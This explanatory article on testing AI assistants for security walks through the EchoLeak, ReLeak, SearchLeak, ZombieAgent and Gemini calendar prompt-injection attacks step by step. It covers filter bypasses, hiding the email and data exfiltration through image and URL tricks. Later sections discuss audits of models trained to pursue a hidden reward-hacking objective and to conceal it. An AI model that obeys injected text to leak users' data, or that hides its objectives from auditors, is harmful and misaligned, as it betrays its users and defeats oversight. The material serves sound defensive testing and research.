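Aim Labs built a working attack, but nobody has reported a real theft. Three days after the disclosure, the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed exploitation as "none". According to Aim Labs, Microsoft confirmed that no customers were affected. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* reports only that there was no evidence of malicious use. This weaker claim is easier to defend, because the flaw stayed open for about four months after its discovery and a victim would have seen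 little more than a broken image.

### From the inbox to the attacker's server

*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) is Aim Labs' own account of the attack. Copilot first has to retrieve the email, but the attacker doesn't know what the employee will ask. The attacker could study the target and guess, send many emails on different subjects, or send one long email with separate sections on many subjects. Aim Labs chose the long email and repeated the instructions in every section.

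This method relies on chunking. Splitting a document weakened most PoisonedRAG texts, but it helped Aim Labs because each chunk was complete on its own. As outsiders, the researchers didn't know how Copilot's retrieval worked, or even whether it used vectors. Ravia reports that Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics, but gives no success rate.

Microsoft had a classifier to stop injected instructions before they reached the model. Aim Labs got past it by wording the email as a request to the employee. Ravia argues that such emails are inherently hard to detect because the same text could be a genuine request to a colleague.

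The email instructed the model to pick the most sensitive information in its context and write it into a web address on the attacker's server. The context could include the chat history, retrieved documents and the names of the user and the organisation. Aim Labs calls this an "LLM scope violation", meaning that text from an untrusted outsider makes the model use trusted internal data without the user's consent.

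The address then had to get past two more controls. Copilot removed outside links from its answers, but its filter caught only some ways of writing them. A user would also have to click a link, so Aim Labs switched to an image, which the browser loads automatically. Microsoft's settings let the browser load images only from approved addresses, most of them Microsoft's own.

Aim Labs searched that list for a service that would fetch another address on request. One SharePoint service did, but only if the employee had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. A Teams service required no invitation. When the browser requested an image from Teams, Teams contacted the attacker's server, and the private data arrived as part of the address.

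### The chain as a tree

Ravia describes a chain of steps. Drawn as a tree, it has a sequential AND node at the root, with three subgoals that the attacker must reach in order:

- Get the email in front of the model (AND)
  - the email arrives in the mailbox
  - Copilot retrieves it (OR: the attacker guesses the question, sends many emails, or sends one long email)
  - the injection filter misses it
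- Get private data into a web address in the answer (AND)
  - the model's context contains private data
  - the model follows the email's instructions
  - the link filter misses the address
- Get that address requested (OR)
  - the employee clicks a link
  - the browser loads an image through SharePoint, after the employee accepts an invitation
  - the browser loads an image through Teams

The tree combines three ways to get the email retrieved with three ways to get data out, which makes nine attacks. Only the three that send data out through Teams work if the employee does nothing but ask an ordinary question.

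The link filter appears once, above the OR node, because all three exits depended on the same gap. Drawing it under each exit would make one weakness look like three. Aim Labs also put an instruction in the email for Copilot not to mention the email. The tree leaves this instruction out because the data escapes either way, but it would belong in a tree whose goal is to steal data unnoticed.

The subgoals are close to what the software developer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": private data, exposure to an attacker's text and a way to send data out. Willison (2025) describes EchoLeak as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. One of the earlier attacks was on Copilot. *Trust No AI* (2024) recounts that a researcher found in February 2024 that a phishing email could make Copilot collect data from the inbox and put it in a link, which the user then had to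 click. Microsoft fixed that flaw in July 2024. EchoLeak's new element was a way to send the data out without a click.

### Who controlled each step

| Step | Who controlled it | Fix that would have broken the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Email arrives | Sender; customer, through mail rules | Refuse email from outside |
| Copilot retrieves it | Microsoft; the sender influences it through the text | Leave outside email out unless the employee asks for it |
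| Injection filter misses it | Microsoft | A filter that catches the email |
| Context contains private data | Microsoft; customer, through access rights | Never combine outside email and internal data in one answer |
| Model follows the instructions | Microsoft, using OpenAI's GPT-4 | A model that ignores instructions in retrieved text |
| Link filter misses the address | Microsoft | Remove outside addresses however the model writes them |
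| Address is requested | Microsoft; the employee, for a click or an invitation | Close every exit |

Any one of these fixes would have been enough if it worked every time. The last is the hardest to get right because an attacker needs only one open exit. If Microsoft had closed only the Teams exit, an attacker could still have used SharePoint or a link, although both need some action from the employee. The link filter also has to catch an outside address nested inside a Microsoft one, which is how the Teams request carried the data.

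Customers had very little control over the attack. Refusing all outside email is impractical for most companies, and tighter access rights reduce what can leak but don't prevent a leak. Ravia knows of no administrator setting that would have prevented the attack. Reddy and Gujral say Microsoft's patches reportedly added options to restrict Copilot's use of outside messages, which would give customers some control over the second step.

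An attacker can keep rewording the email to try to get past a better injection filter or a more resistant model, because both defenses depend on how the email is worded. Separating outside email from internal data doesn't, but it makes Copilot less useful, since an employee could no longer ask it to compare a customer's email with the company's contract.

Reddy and Gujral compare eight defences in a table. They expect labelling untrusted text to stop the scope violation but not the data theft. Under an AND node, reliably stopping the scope violation would also stop the theft, so their rating makes sense only if some instructions still get through. They call the table theoretical but also refer to coverage "in our tests", although they ran no experiments. The table is a useful guide to where each defence acts, but it doesn't measure how well any of them works.

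The public record doesn't show which step Microsoft repaired, so customers can't tell whether the fix separated outside email from private data or only blocked the routes for sending data out that Aim Labs had found.

### Which tests would have reached the flaw

The comparison below is based on the tree and doesn't describe what Microsoft tested. It covers three kinds of test: one of the language model alone, one in which the tester types into Copilot as an employee, and one in which the tester can also send email to that employee from outside.

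| Step | Model alone | Chat box | Mailbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot retrieves the email | no | no | yes |
| Injection filter misses it | no | no | yes |
| Model puts private data in an address | yes | partly | yes |
| Link filter misses the address | no | yes | yes |
| Browser requests it through an approved service | no | yes | yes |

A tester with access only to the model could put an email and a confidential document in one prompt and see whether the model follows instructions in the email. This test might well have revealed the weakness, but it would not have shown whether Copilot would retrieve such an email or whether the data could leave the system.

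A tester could also use the chat box to test the end of the chain, where data leaves Copilot. They could ask for links and images written in different ways, watch which ones the browser loads, and try the approved addresses one by one. This could have uncovered both the gap in the link filter and the Teams service. The finding would still have been easy to dismiss, because it shows employees sending out data they can already read. In the table, "partly" means that the instructions come from the user, so the test doesn't show whether the model would obey an outsider's email.

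Only the mailbox test covers the whole attack, and even that test can miss the flaw. The tester needs a server that logs incoming requests, because the employee sees at most a broken image, and a tester who judged by Copilot's answer would probably record a pass. The tester also needs to ask several questions. If Copilot has a one-in-five chance of retrieving the email for each question, independently, a tester who asks once will miss the flaw 80 per cent of the time. Asking ten questions reduces that to about 11 per cent.

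The tester also needs enough time. Aim Labs ran into the link filter, then the list of approved addresses, then the SharePoint invitation. A team with only a few days could have stopped at any of these and reported that the control worked. Microsoft could avoid this problem by testing the steps separately. For example, it could place the email directly in the model's context or turn off one filter to see what the next one catches, though an outside tester usually can't do either.

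### The same nodes in 2026

Researchers disclosed several similar attacks in 2026. In all of them, the attacker's text reached the model, the model had access to private data, and there was a way to send that data out. The attacks differed most in how the data could get out.

| Attack | Way in | Click needed? | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZombieAgent (ChatGPT with Gmail) | email | no | addresses opened from OpenAI's servers |
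| Calendar flaw (Google Gemini) | calendar invitation | no | calendar event visible to the attacker |
| SearchLeak (Microsoft 365 Copilot) | prepared link | yes | image, through Bing |
| ReLeak (Microsoft 365 Copilot) | email | no | image through Bing, saved file, or code |

*ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) is the closest work to EchoLeak. It presents three attacks on Copilot from the laboratory that found EchoLeak, which is now part of the security company Cato Networks. Copilot retrieves a malicious email during a normal request, follows its instructions and reveals the data (Nexo Causal, *ReLeak*, 2026). The three attacks differ in how the data leaves Copilot.

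Pravda.ru's *Ваш рабочий ИИ молча пересылает секреты*, a Russian news report, gives the fullest description of how the data got out. In the first attack, the browser loaded an image through Bing. In the second, Copilot saved a file containing a link, and Microsoft's background processes contacted the attacker's server one to eight minutes after the conversation ended. In the third, Copilot ran code that sent the data out directly, although Microsoft's documentation said the sandbox blocked outgoing traffic.

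Stricter rules for loading images would have blocked only the first route for getting data out. A tester who stopped watching the server when the chat ended would have missed the second, and an analyst who relied on the documentation would have rated the third unlikely.

According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), Microsoft released fixes on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November, and the researchers knew of no real attacks. An attacker who knew all three ways to get data out could have used at least one of them until the last fix.

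Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes an attack that starts when the victim clicks a link to a genuine Microsoft page. Part of the link's address becomes a request to Copilot. The attacker doesn't need Copilot to retrieve an email, so a filter on retrieved documents has nothing to check. Copilot had a control that made images in its answers harmless, but it acted only once the answer was complete, after the browser had already loaded the image. Varonis notes that the attack needed every weakness in the chain, so the attack is an AND node.

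A chat-box test could have found SearchLeak, because the attacker's text enters where the user's would. Reprompt, an attack that Varonis disclosed in January, was also a warning, because it entered the consumer version of Copilot the same way. The Hacker News' *Researchers Reveal Reprompt Attack Allowing Single-Click Data Exfiltration From Microsoft Copilot* (2026) reported that Reprompt didn't affect business customers of Microsoft 365 Copilot. Five months after disclosing Reprompt, Varonis showed that the method worked on the business product's search page.

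The ChatGPT case began in 2025 with ShadowLeak, an attack in which a crafted email made ChatGPT's research agent visit a web address containing data from the user's inbox. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that a company monitoring its own computers might see no trace of the request, because it came from OpenAI's servers. OpenAI then stopped ChatGPT from adding data to web addresses.

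ZombieAgent got around that fix, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*. The attacker supplied a set of prebuilt web addresses, one for each character, and ChatGPT opened them in an order that spelled out the data. OpenAI fixed this in mid-December 2025, and the researcher published the attack in January. The EchoLeak tree would therefore need an alternative to "get private data into a web address", in which the choice and order of addresses reveal the data.

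The Gemini attack did not use a web address. The Hacker News' *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites* (2026) describes a calendar invitation with instructions in its event description. When the user asked about their schedule, Gemini created a new calendar event containing a summary of the user's private meetings. In many company configurations, the attacker could read that event. Here the customer did have some control over how the data left, through its calendar-sharing settings. A tester who only logged web requests would have missed the leak. To find it, they would have had to sign in as the attacker and look at the calendar.

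## Setting a test's scope: a retrieval assistant and Singapore's testing pilot

To find EchoLeak, a tester needed permission to email an employee from outside the company. The people commissioning a test decide whether to allow this when they write its scope, often before they know which attack routes matter. For RAG systems, they can start from the catalogue of known risks in *A Security Meta-Model for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Nouyep, Salva and Puys, 2026), which comes with six questions for picking out the risks relevant to a particular system.

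### Six questions and 41 risks

The catalogue draws on 43 publications and contains 38 attacks, 41 risks and 72 defences. Each attack enters through an attack surface, a part of the system that an attacker can reach. Four surfaces exist in every RAG system: the documents being added to the corpus, the user's question, the retriever, and the model that writes the answer. Four more exist only in some systems: a knowledge graph (a network of linked facts), encoders for images and other media, a memory of earlier conversations, and an orchestrator that plans and carries out actions.

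Documents are the most common entry point, used by 16 of the 38 attacks, and 14 of those 16 poison the corpus. The steps that split and index the documents have no attack surface of their own, because an attacker can reach them only through an earlier step.

| Question | Possible answers | Effect on the 41 risks |
|---|---|---|
| What kind of RAG system is it? | text only; knowledge graph; images and other media | no knowledge graph removes one risk; no other media removes four |
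| Where do documents come from? | internal; authenticated; open | internal makes four less likely |
| Who can reach it over a network? | nobody (isolated); internal users; the public | isolated removes two |
| Does it remember conversations? | yes; no | no removes one |
| Where does the model run? | on the premises; in the cloud; both | cloud or both makes three more serious |
| Can it take actions? | yes; no | yes adds the orchestrator surface |

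Nouyep and colleagues apply the questions to an online shop's search engine. It handles images as well as text, takes documents from open sources, serves the public, remembers conversations and uses a model in the cloud, but it can't take actions. This excludes only one of the 41 risks, knowledge graph poisoning, because the shop has no knowledge graph. Three of the remaining risks concern confidentiality and become more serious because an outside company processes the data.

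Changing the answers doesn't shorten the list much. If the shop's search engine handled only text and kept no memory, five more risks would drop out, leaving 35. Isolating it from the network as well would leave 33, the fewest any combination of answers can give. Nouyep and colleagues say the filter is mainly useful for telling the risks apart, so that a team knows which to look at first.

The answer about where documents come from removes no risks. If all documents come from inside the company, four poisoning risks become less likely but stay on the list. That seems right, since a dishonest employee or someone with a stolen password could still add a false document. The middle answer, authenticated sources, has no effect in the filter, so a shop that checks its sellers' identities gets the same list as one that accepts pages from anyone.

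The filter is weakest on actions. Answering "yes" there adds the orchestrator surface, but none of the 43 publications supplied an attack for it, so the number of risks doesn't change. If the shop let its search engine issue refunds, the count would still be 40. A reader of the OpenClaw trees would expect it to rise, because the worst harms there came from what the agent could do. The unchanged count reflects which publications are in the catalogue, so it is a poor measure of the danger.

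The catalogue also treats every attack separately. EchoLeak would appear as an injection and a data leak, with nothing to show that the attacker needed both. A team can use the catalogue to find leaves, but still needs a tree to show how they combine. The entries depend on one person's reading of the literature, and Nouyep and colleagues have not yet tried the filter on a production system.

### Three scopes for one assistant

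A simpler shop, invented for this example, has an assistant that handles only text, keeps no memory and answers customers' questions from product pages that sellers upload. An outside supplier provides the model. The table compares three scopes for testing the assistant: the model's interface alone, the whole application with a fixed set of genuine pages, and the whole application with testers allowed to upload malicious pages.

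| Leaf | Model's interface | Application, clean corpus | Application, planting allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model follows instructions that a customer types | yes | yes | yes |
| Shop's filters miss those instructions | no | yes | yes |
| Genuine pages make the answers less safe | no | yes | yes |
| Assistant reveals a page the customer may not see | no | yes | yes |
| Shop accepts a malicious page from a seller | no | no | yes |
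| Retriever selects the malicious page | no | no | yes |
| Model does what the malicious page says | partly | partly | yes |
| Attacker gets into the supplier's training data | no | no | no |

"Partly" means the tester can paste a malicious page into the prompt or the chat. The model then receives the text as a user's message, as in the chat-box test for EchoLeak. It also doesn't receive the genuine pages that made PoisonedRAG's planted texts less effective.

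With a clean corpus, the tester can repeat a question after each change to the software and know that the documents haven't changed. The test can also reveal the problem that An and colleagues found, in which harmless documents made several models less safe. But it can't show whether a seller can poison the corpus.

Permission to plant documents covers three more leaves only if the tester uses the same upload form as a seller. Writing the malicious page straight into the search index skips the shop's checks, so the test shows what would happen after a successful upload but not whether an upload would succeed. Direct insertion is still useful when the form rejects the tester's first attempts, because the tester can go on to check whether the retriever or the model would stop a malicious page that got past the form.

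In *AI pentest scoping playbook*, the security practitioner devansh lists many questions to settle before a test. Two of them, who controls ingestion and whether testers may inject malicious documents, separate the second scope from the third. The playbook, a personal blog post, says that testing the model but not the document store is a common mistake, though it gives no data on how common. The hospital trees show one way to make this mistake, since a score based on the easiest path reflected the chat window and left out the knowledge base.

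### Three reasons for leaving something out

devansh recommends writing down everything the testers will not touch. The examples include the production system when testers have only a staging copy (a separate copy made for testing), tricks played on employees, outside services that the company doesn't control, and forbidden types of attack. Such a list prevents misunderstandings during the test. To be of use in an attack tree, it also needs a reason beside each item.

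The analyst can close a leaf if the component it targets doesn't exist. The shop's assistant has no memory of earlier conversations, for example, so an attacker can't plant anything there. If the shop later adds a memory, the analyst has to reopen that leaf. Design changes can also alter the other answers about the system, so the team needs to go back over the six questions whenever it makes one.

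A test may also leave out a leaf because someone else owns the component and hasn't given permission to test it. For example, the shop can't test how the supplier protects its training data. It can ask the supplier for evidence, but a lack of permission to test doesn't show that the data is safe, so the leaf stays open.

The team may also lack the budget to test a leaf. If it spends all ten days on the upload form, it has no time to check whether customers can see each other's documents. That leaf stays open to attackers, who have their own budgets.

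Only the first of these reasons is about the attack; the others are about how the test was arranged. But in an out-of-scope list without reasons, "conversation memory" and "supplier's training data" look the same, and a manager who reads the list six months later may assume both have been ruled out as risks.

### Carrying "untested" up the tree

The simplest calculation for the safe marked each leaf as possible or impossible. A tree used for planning tests needs a third value, untested. In the example below, "possible" means that testers carried out the step at least once. "Impossible" means that the component doesn't exist or that the testers agree a control blocks the step. "Untested" covers every other step, whether it wasn't tested because of ownership or budget.

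If we rank the values from impossible through untested to possible, an OR node takes the highest value among its children and an AND node takes the lowest. An OR node with an untested child is therefore untested unless another child is possible. An AND node with an untested child is untested unless another child is impossible. The logician Stephen Kleene gave the same rules for a third truth value meaning "unknown".

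Suppose the attacker wants the shop's assistant to send customers to a fake payment page. There are three ways to do it:

- Through a seller's page (AND)
  - the shop accepts the page
  - the retriever selects it
  - the model repeats the link
- Through a false memory of an earlier conversation
- Through a model that somebody tampered with at the supplier

The next table shows three possible outcomes for this tree. In the first, the testers had only a clean corpus, but they pasted a malicious page into the chat and the model repeated the page's link. In the second, they could plant pages, and the attack worked. In the third, the upload form removed every outside link, and the testers were satisfied that it always would.

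| Node | Clean corpus | Planting works | Upload form blocks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop accepts the page | untested | possible | impossible |
| Retriever selects it | untested | possible | untested |
| Model repeats the link | possible | possible | possible |
| **Seller's page (AND)** | untested | possible | impossible |
| **False memory** | impossible | impossible | impossible |
| **Tampered model** | untested | untested | untested |
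| **Fake payment page (OR)** | untested | possible | untested |

With the clean corpus, the seller's route is untested because two of its steps are, and the root is untested as well. If the team had entered its untested leaves as impossible, the seller's route and the tampered model would both have come out as impossible, as would the root, and the shop would have had a clean result even though nobody had tried either attack.

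The last column shows how AND and OR nodes differ. The seller's route is an AND node, so one blocked step closes it, even though nobody has tested the retriever. A tester with little time should therefore start an AND node with the step most likely to be impossible. The root is an OR node, so the whole tree remains "untested" while the supplier's model is untested, even though the other two routes are closed.

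In the middle column, the root is possible whatever the supplier does, so the untested route doesn't affect the result until the shop repairs the upload form. The repair then changes the root from possible to untested, rather than to impossible, because that route still hasn't been tested.

Coverage also depends on whether the shop counts leaves or attacks. After the clean-corpus test, it could report that it had dealt with two of the five leaves. But the tree contains three attacks, and only the false memory is settled, which the shop knew before the testers arrived.

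These rules can give the wrong result when testers try the steps of an AND node separately. One page might get through the upload form, a second might rank highly, and a third might make the model repeat a link. Every child node would be marked possible, even if no single page could do all three. In PoisonedRAG, for example, texts containing only the question were retrieved but failed at the next step. The final test therefore has to take the same page through all three steps.

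### How Singapore's pilot chose its tests

The Global AI Assurance Pilot shows how companies set the scope of real tests. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), launched it in February 2025. According to the foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025), the pilot matched 17 organisations that deploy AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms. Thirteen of the 17 applications used RAG. The rules required an outside tester, an application that was live or intended to go live, and a test of the application, not only its underlying model.

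IMDA and the foundation didn't ask for the test results, so the pilot can show how companies chose their tests but not how many weaknesses the testers found or missed.

Most deployers were more worried about mistakes than about attackers. In the pilot's chart of priority risks, inaccurate answers lead with 15 applications, while security and data disclosure have three each. This affects what we can learn from the pilot about attack trees, because a company that worries about wrong answers will test whether the retriever finds the right documents but may never ask whether somebody could plant a false one.

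Testers' access to the applications varied. Ten testers used their own testing platforms, which were hard to install inside a deployer's network in the time available. They could still work through an API, the interface that lets one program send requests to another, or use records of inputs and outputs anonymized by the deployer. In at least two cases, the deployer gave the tester access to a staging copy. Confidentiality, privacy or security rules caused difficulties in five cases, sometimes by restricting access to the application itself. In four cases, the testers lacked detailed records of what happened inside the application, which made its intermediate steps hard to test.

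Most testers also ran only a few hundred cases, and choosing what to test took up much of the time. If an attack works one time in a hundred, a tester who runs 300 independent cases has about a 5 per cent chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of missing it. If it works one time in a thousand, the chance rises to about 74 per cent. Testers who mark a leaf as impossible after a run of failures should record the number of attempts beside it.

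Testers can easily underestimate how many prompts they need. In a guest article in the pilot report, Safeer Mohiuddin of the testing firm Guardrails AI says that catching a failure that occurs 0.01 per cent of the time, with 99.99 per cent confidence, takes approximately 10,000 prompts for each type of risk. But if the prompts are independent, 10,000 of them give only a 63 per cent chance of seeing such a failure even once. For 99.99 per cent, the tester would need about 92,000.

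### Inside the pipeline or only at the output

Three of the RAG applications show how far apart the scopes were.

| Application | What the testers worked with | Retrieval tested separately? |
|---|---|---|
| Unique's investment research assistant | document search and finished answers | yes |
| A wealth manager's research assistant | answers, their probabilities and two sizes of corpus | partly |
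| ultra mAInds' company search platform | a chat API | no |

Unique makes an assistant that helps bank staff research investments. Unique's *AI Verify Foundation* explains that the testing firm QuantPi examined the document search as well as the finished answers. One measure was whether a relevant passage appeared among those retrieved. Another was the mean reciprocal rank, which scores each question as 1 divided by the position of the first relevant passage, then averages the scores. If that passage comes first for one question and fourth for another, the scores are 1 and ¼, and the mean is 0.625.

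QuantPi ran about 200 tests. Unique supplied half, and QuantPi made the other half by altering questions, for example with typing errors. The results showed where poor retrieval was causing poor answers, and Unique changed its search and prompts. The work took about 76 hours, 60 of them QuantPi's. Many of the pilot's testing projects took 50 to 100 hours, so looking inside the pipeline didn't take unusually long in this case.

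Unique still withheld some internal parts, to protect its intellectual property and because time was short. These are the ownership and budget limits described above, and they leave any attacks on those parts untested. Poisoning also went untested. Unique's account describes altered questions but no planted documents. QuantPi's measures would have suited a poisoning test well, because a tester can count how often a malicious passage reaches the top of the results, just as they would for a relevant one.

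AI Verify Foundation's *Wealth Management Institution x LatticeFlow AI* (2025) describes a cleverer way to examine retrieval without seeing the retriever's results. The testing firm LatticeFlow asked questions with the corpus cut down to a few relevant documents, then asked them again with the full corpus. If the answers are faithful to the documents in the first test but get worse in the second, the likely cause is either the search or distraction by the other documents.

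LatticeFlow also had what it calls grey-box access, meaning it could see the probabilities the model gave to its answers. This let it check whether the model was confident when it was wrong. But for privacy reasons, LatticeFlow used its own prompts and documents instead of the wealth manager's. According to the case study, the testing focused on the general-purpose model, which seems inconsistent with the pilot's rule about testing the application.

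To test security, LatticeFlow used two public collections of conversations in which a user tries to get around the system's instructions. These test the leaf for instructions that a user types, but not the leaf for instructions in a document. The wealth manager selects the documents for its corpus, so applying the filter would lower the estimated likelihood of some poisoning risks but wouldn't remove them.

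The third test had the narrowest scope. The company ultra mAInds sells a search platform that can connect to more than 550 online services, and to databases and internal systems. Each connection could let in somebody else's text. AI Verify Foundation's *Ultra mAinds x AIQURIS x AIDX* (2025) reports that the assurance firm AIQURIS first drew up a risk profile, rating security risks as elevated and noting weaknesses that could lead to undetected manipulation.

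The testing firm AIDX then tested two other things, the accuracy of translations and harmful content. It sent 997 sentences for translation and about 160 prompts in each language through the chat API. The harmful-content test explicitly excluded prompt injection. Concentrating on translation made commercial sense, because preserving a document's layout in translation is one of the platform's selling points. Still, the risk profile and the test results together show that a leaf the first firm had flagged was untested when AIDX finished. A three-valued tree would have made this gap visible at once.

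A large number of tests doesn't make up for a narrow scope. For a road safety chatbot, the testing firm Verify AI had a language model write questions from the chatbot's source document. It was one of two testers that used tens or even hundreds of thousands of test cases. AI Verify Foundation's *Verify AI* (2025) lists prompt injection among the risks, but the firm's evaluations treat a model as a black box. More questions of the same kind improve the estimates for the leaves that questions can reach but provide no estimate for the others.

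### What the organisers recommended

One of the organisers' four recommendations is to "look under the hood" by also testing at intermediate points. They concluded that testing outputs alone may not be enough, and that intermediate tests make it easier to find the cause of a failure. These tests take more effort, so they suit applications where mistakes have serious consequences. The organisers call them a necessity for AI agents.

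Their main example comes from Changi General Hospital, where an application summarises medical reports and recommends how often to re-examine a patient. The testing firm Softserve began by comparing the final output with an expert's answer. It then added two checks. The first compared the facts the model had taken from the reports with those an expert had found. The second ran the model's facts through the medical guideline's decision tree to see whether they led to the application's recommendation.

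If the application recommends the wrong interval and the first check fails, the model misread the reports. If the facts are right but the second check fails, the error came later. Ordinary code can run both checks, so the hospital depends less on a second language model to judge the first one's output.

The same access can help testers who play the attacker. The firm Advai attacked Checkmate, a service that checks facts and reports of scams, and refined its attacks using knowledge of how each step of the service passes its work to the next. This is a good reason to give testers a diagram of the system even when a real attacker wouldn't have one, because a tester with ten days may need it to find what an attacker could discover in a year.

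The recommendation has a limit. Unique's test and the hospital's covered the inside of the pipeline, but only with genuine documents. This finds errors in the retriever or the model but doesn't show how either would handle a document written by an attacker. A scope can include every component and still leave out the attacker's best entry point, so it also needs to list entry points and attacker abilities.

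IMDA has since turned some of this experience into guidance. According to AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?*, the consultation draft of IMDA's testing kit covered four risks: hallucination, undesirable content, data disclosure and vulnerability to adversarial attack. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* now has test methods for five. It covers testing both an application's output and its individual components, and advises on how much testing different contexts require and which scores are good enough. The guidelines are voluntary, so a company still has to decide whether testers may plant a document.

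Singapore's AI Safety Institute adapted the kit's process for evaluators. Its *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models* warns that a model with excellent benchmark scores may still fail once a developer adds retrieval, guardrails or the company's own data. This is a reason to test beyond the first of the three scopes. The pilot's successor, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, began in July 2025 and is ongoing, according to OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026).

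### A written scope needs barriers

Letting testers plant documents creates a danger that the narrower scopes mostly avoid, because the assistant may act on a real malicious page. If the shop's staging copy shares a search index with the live system, a customer could receive the tester's fake payment link. If the staging copy uses live customer records, a successful data theft test will send out real customer data.

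devansh's rules of engagement cover some of this. They require written authorisation with names and signatures, forbid testers to take out user data without explicit permission, and have them destroy all test data afterwards. These are sensible rules for people. An assistant that has just accepted instructions from a malicious page won't consult them, and neither will a script with the wrong address in it. The shop has to make the forbidden action fail.

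For the fictional shop, this means a separate index, invented customer records, and passwords that work only on the staging copy and expire when the test ends. The wealth manager in the pilot went further and had LatticeFlow install its testing software in an offline sandbox, where a mistake in the software was very unlikely to send documents to an outside server.

Testers should check that such a barrier works before relying on it, since data left the sandbox in the third ReLeak attack despite Microsoft's documentation. They can check in a few minutes by sending a harmless request to a server they control.

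Barriers also change what the test can establish. In an offline sandbox, an image containing stolen data can't load, so the attack fails. The live assistant has a network connection, so the leaf is still untested for that system. The shop can test it by letting the staging copy contact only one server, owned by the testers, that records every request.

The staging copy has to resemble the live system in other ways too. AI Verify Foundation's *Internal GenAI Chatbot* (2025), on a retrieval chatbot at the Singapore bank UOB, says that testing in a highly regulated environment requires a highly representative mock-up of the production system. If the copy has an older upload filter or a much smaller corpus, a planted page may succeed or fail for reasons that don't apply to customers. The testers should record these differences next to the leaves they affect. After the test, they should delete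 the planted pages and then search for them, since the index may still hold passages from deleted pages.

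## Finding a hidden objective: what testers learn without seeing inside the model

One leaf of the online shop's tree, a model that somebody had tampered with at the supplier, stayed untested under every scope. The shop can send the model prompts, but it can't see the weights or the training data. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment on how much that access matters. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic trained a model to pursue a secret objective, then asked four teams to find it.

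### Training the objective in

Many developers train language models using a reward model, a second model that scores answers roughly as human raters would. Reward models make systematic errors, and a language model can learn to exploit them. The secret objective was to write whatever reward models score highly, even if the user wouldn't want it.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, later repeated the training on an openly available model. Both versions had three stages:

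1. **Knowledge.** The model read synthetic documents describing 52 biases that reward models supposedly have, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes, unnecessary decimal places and film recommendations.
2. **Behaviour.** Further training rewarded answers that exploited these biases. The researchers left five biases out of this stage, and the model exploited those too, although it had only read about them. This suggests that it had learned a general objective and not just a list of habits.
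3. **Concealment.** The researchers tried to make the model confess, then trained it to give answers that revealed nothing. One of the 52 biases fitted this stage well: reward models supposedly give very low scores to answers that admit such flaws.

Anyone who asked for a recipe could see the habits. To find the objective, a tester had to work out what the habits had in common. Knowing that would also help predict the model's behavior in untested situations.

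### Three teams that found it and one that didn't

The four teams knew neither the objective nor how the researchers had trained the model. Three teams could examine the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send prompts through an API and did not find it.

The successful teams' methods included attacking the model's behaviour, searching the training data and using sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's internal activations down into features, each of which tends to respond to certain kinds of content. A tester can check which features are active when the model adds chocolate to a recipe, then look for training documents that activate the same ones. In this experiment, the documents described the biases in plain language, so a team that found a few of them had much of the answer. A real supplier's training data would rarely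 describe a model's biases so plainly.

One team's failure is weak evidence that testers need to see inside the model. If access made no difference and one of the four teams was going to fail anyway, the restricted team would have a one-in-four chance of being the one that failed. That team also lacked both the weights and the training data, so its failure can't show which of them mattered.

A team with only an API could also get information about the objective, provided the API accepted prompts in an unusual format. In one method, the tester has the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. In another, the model continues a text about "the assistant" in the third person. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, the original study found that these methods revealed information about the biases in 1.2 and 11.4 per cent of samples respectively. At the higher rate, 25 independent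 samples give a 95 per cent chance of at least one revealing text, though the tester would still have to recognise it and work out the objective.

In the replication, both methods almost entirely stopped working after the concealment stage, based on 100 samples with each. The drop is clearly real for the third-person method, since a method that works 11.4 per cent of the time would almost never fail 100 times in a row. The test was too small to show whether the other method got worse, because even with a 1.2 per cent success rate, it would produce nothing in 100 samples about 30 per cent of the time.

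The replication did find a sign of the objective inside the model. One feature was active when the model quoted populations, recommended films or urged people to vote, and also when it read the documents about biases. But before this training, the same feature responded mainly to chemistry and other technical text, so its usual meaning would not have revealed the objective. Nobody ran an audit with the replicated model, and Sheshadri and colleagues don't know whether the feature would have led an audit team to the objective.

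### The same comparison on 56 models

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared auditing tools on a much larger scale. The researchers trained copies of the open model Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Some copies learned the behaviour from documents describing it and others from example conversations. The researchers also trained the copies not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method, which gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

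An AI agent did the auditing, so the researchers could repeat each audit 16 times. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the model it was auditing, and in most set-ups it had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and the audit counted as a success if any of them was right.

| Extra tool | Access needed | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None, chat only | black-box | 35.5% |
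| Continuing plain text, with a helper model | black-box | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | black-box | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of a reply, with a helper model | black-box | 51.6% |
| Any of those three without the helper | black-box | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | white-box | 22.3% |

The helper writes many varied prompts, runs them all and gives the agent the results. The tool was useful only with this helper. When the agent had to write its own prompts for continuing plain text, it didn't use the tool at all in two thirds of its audits.

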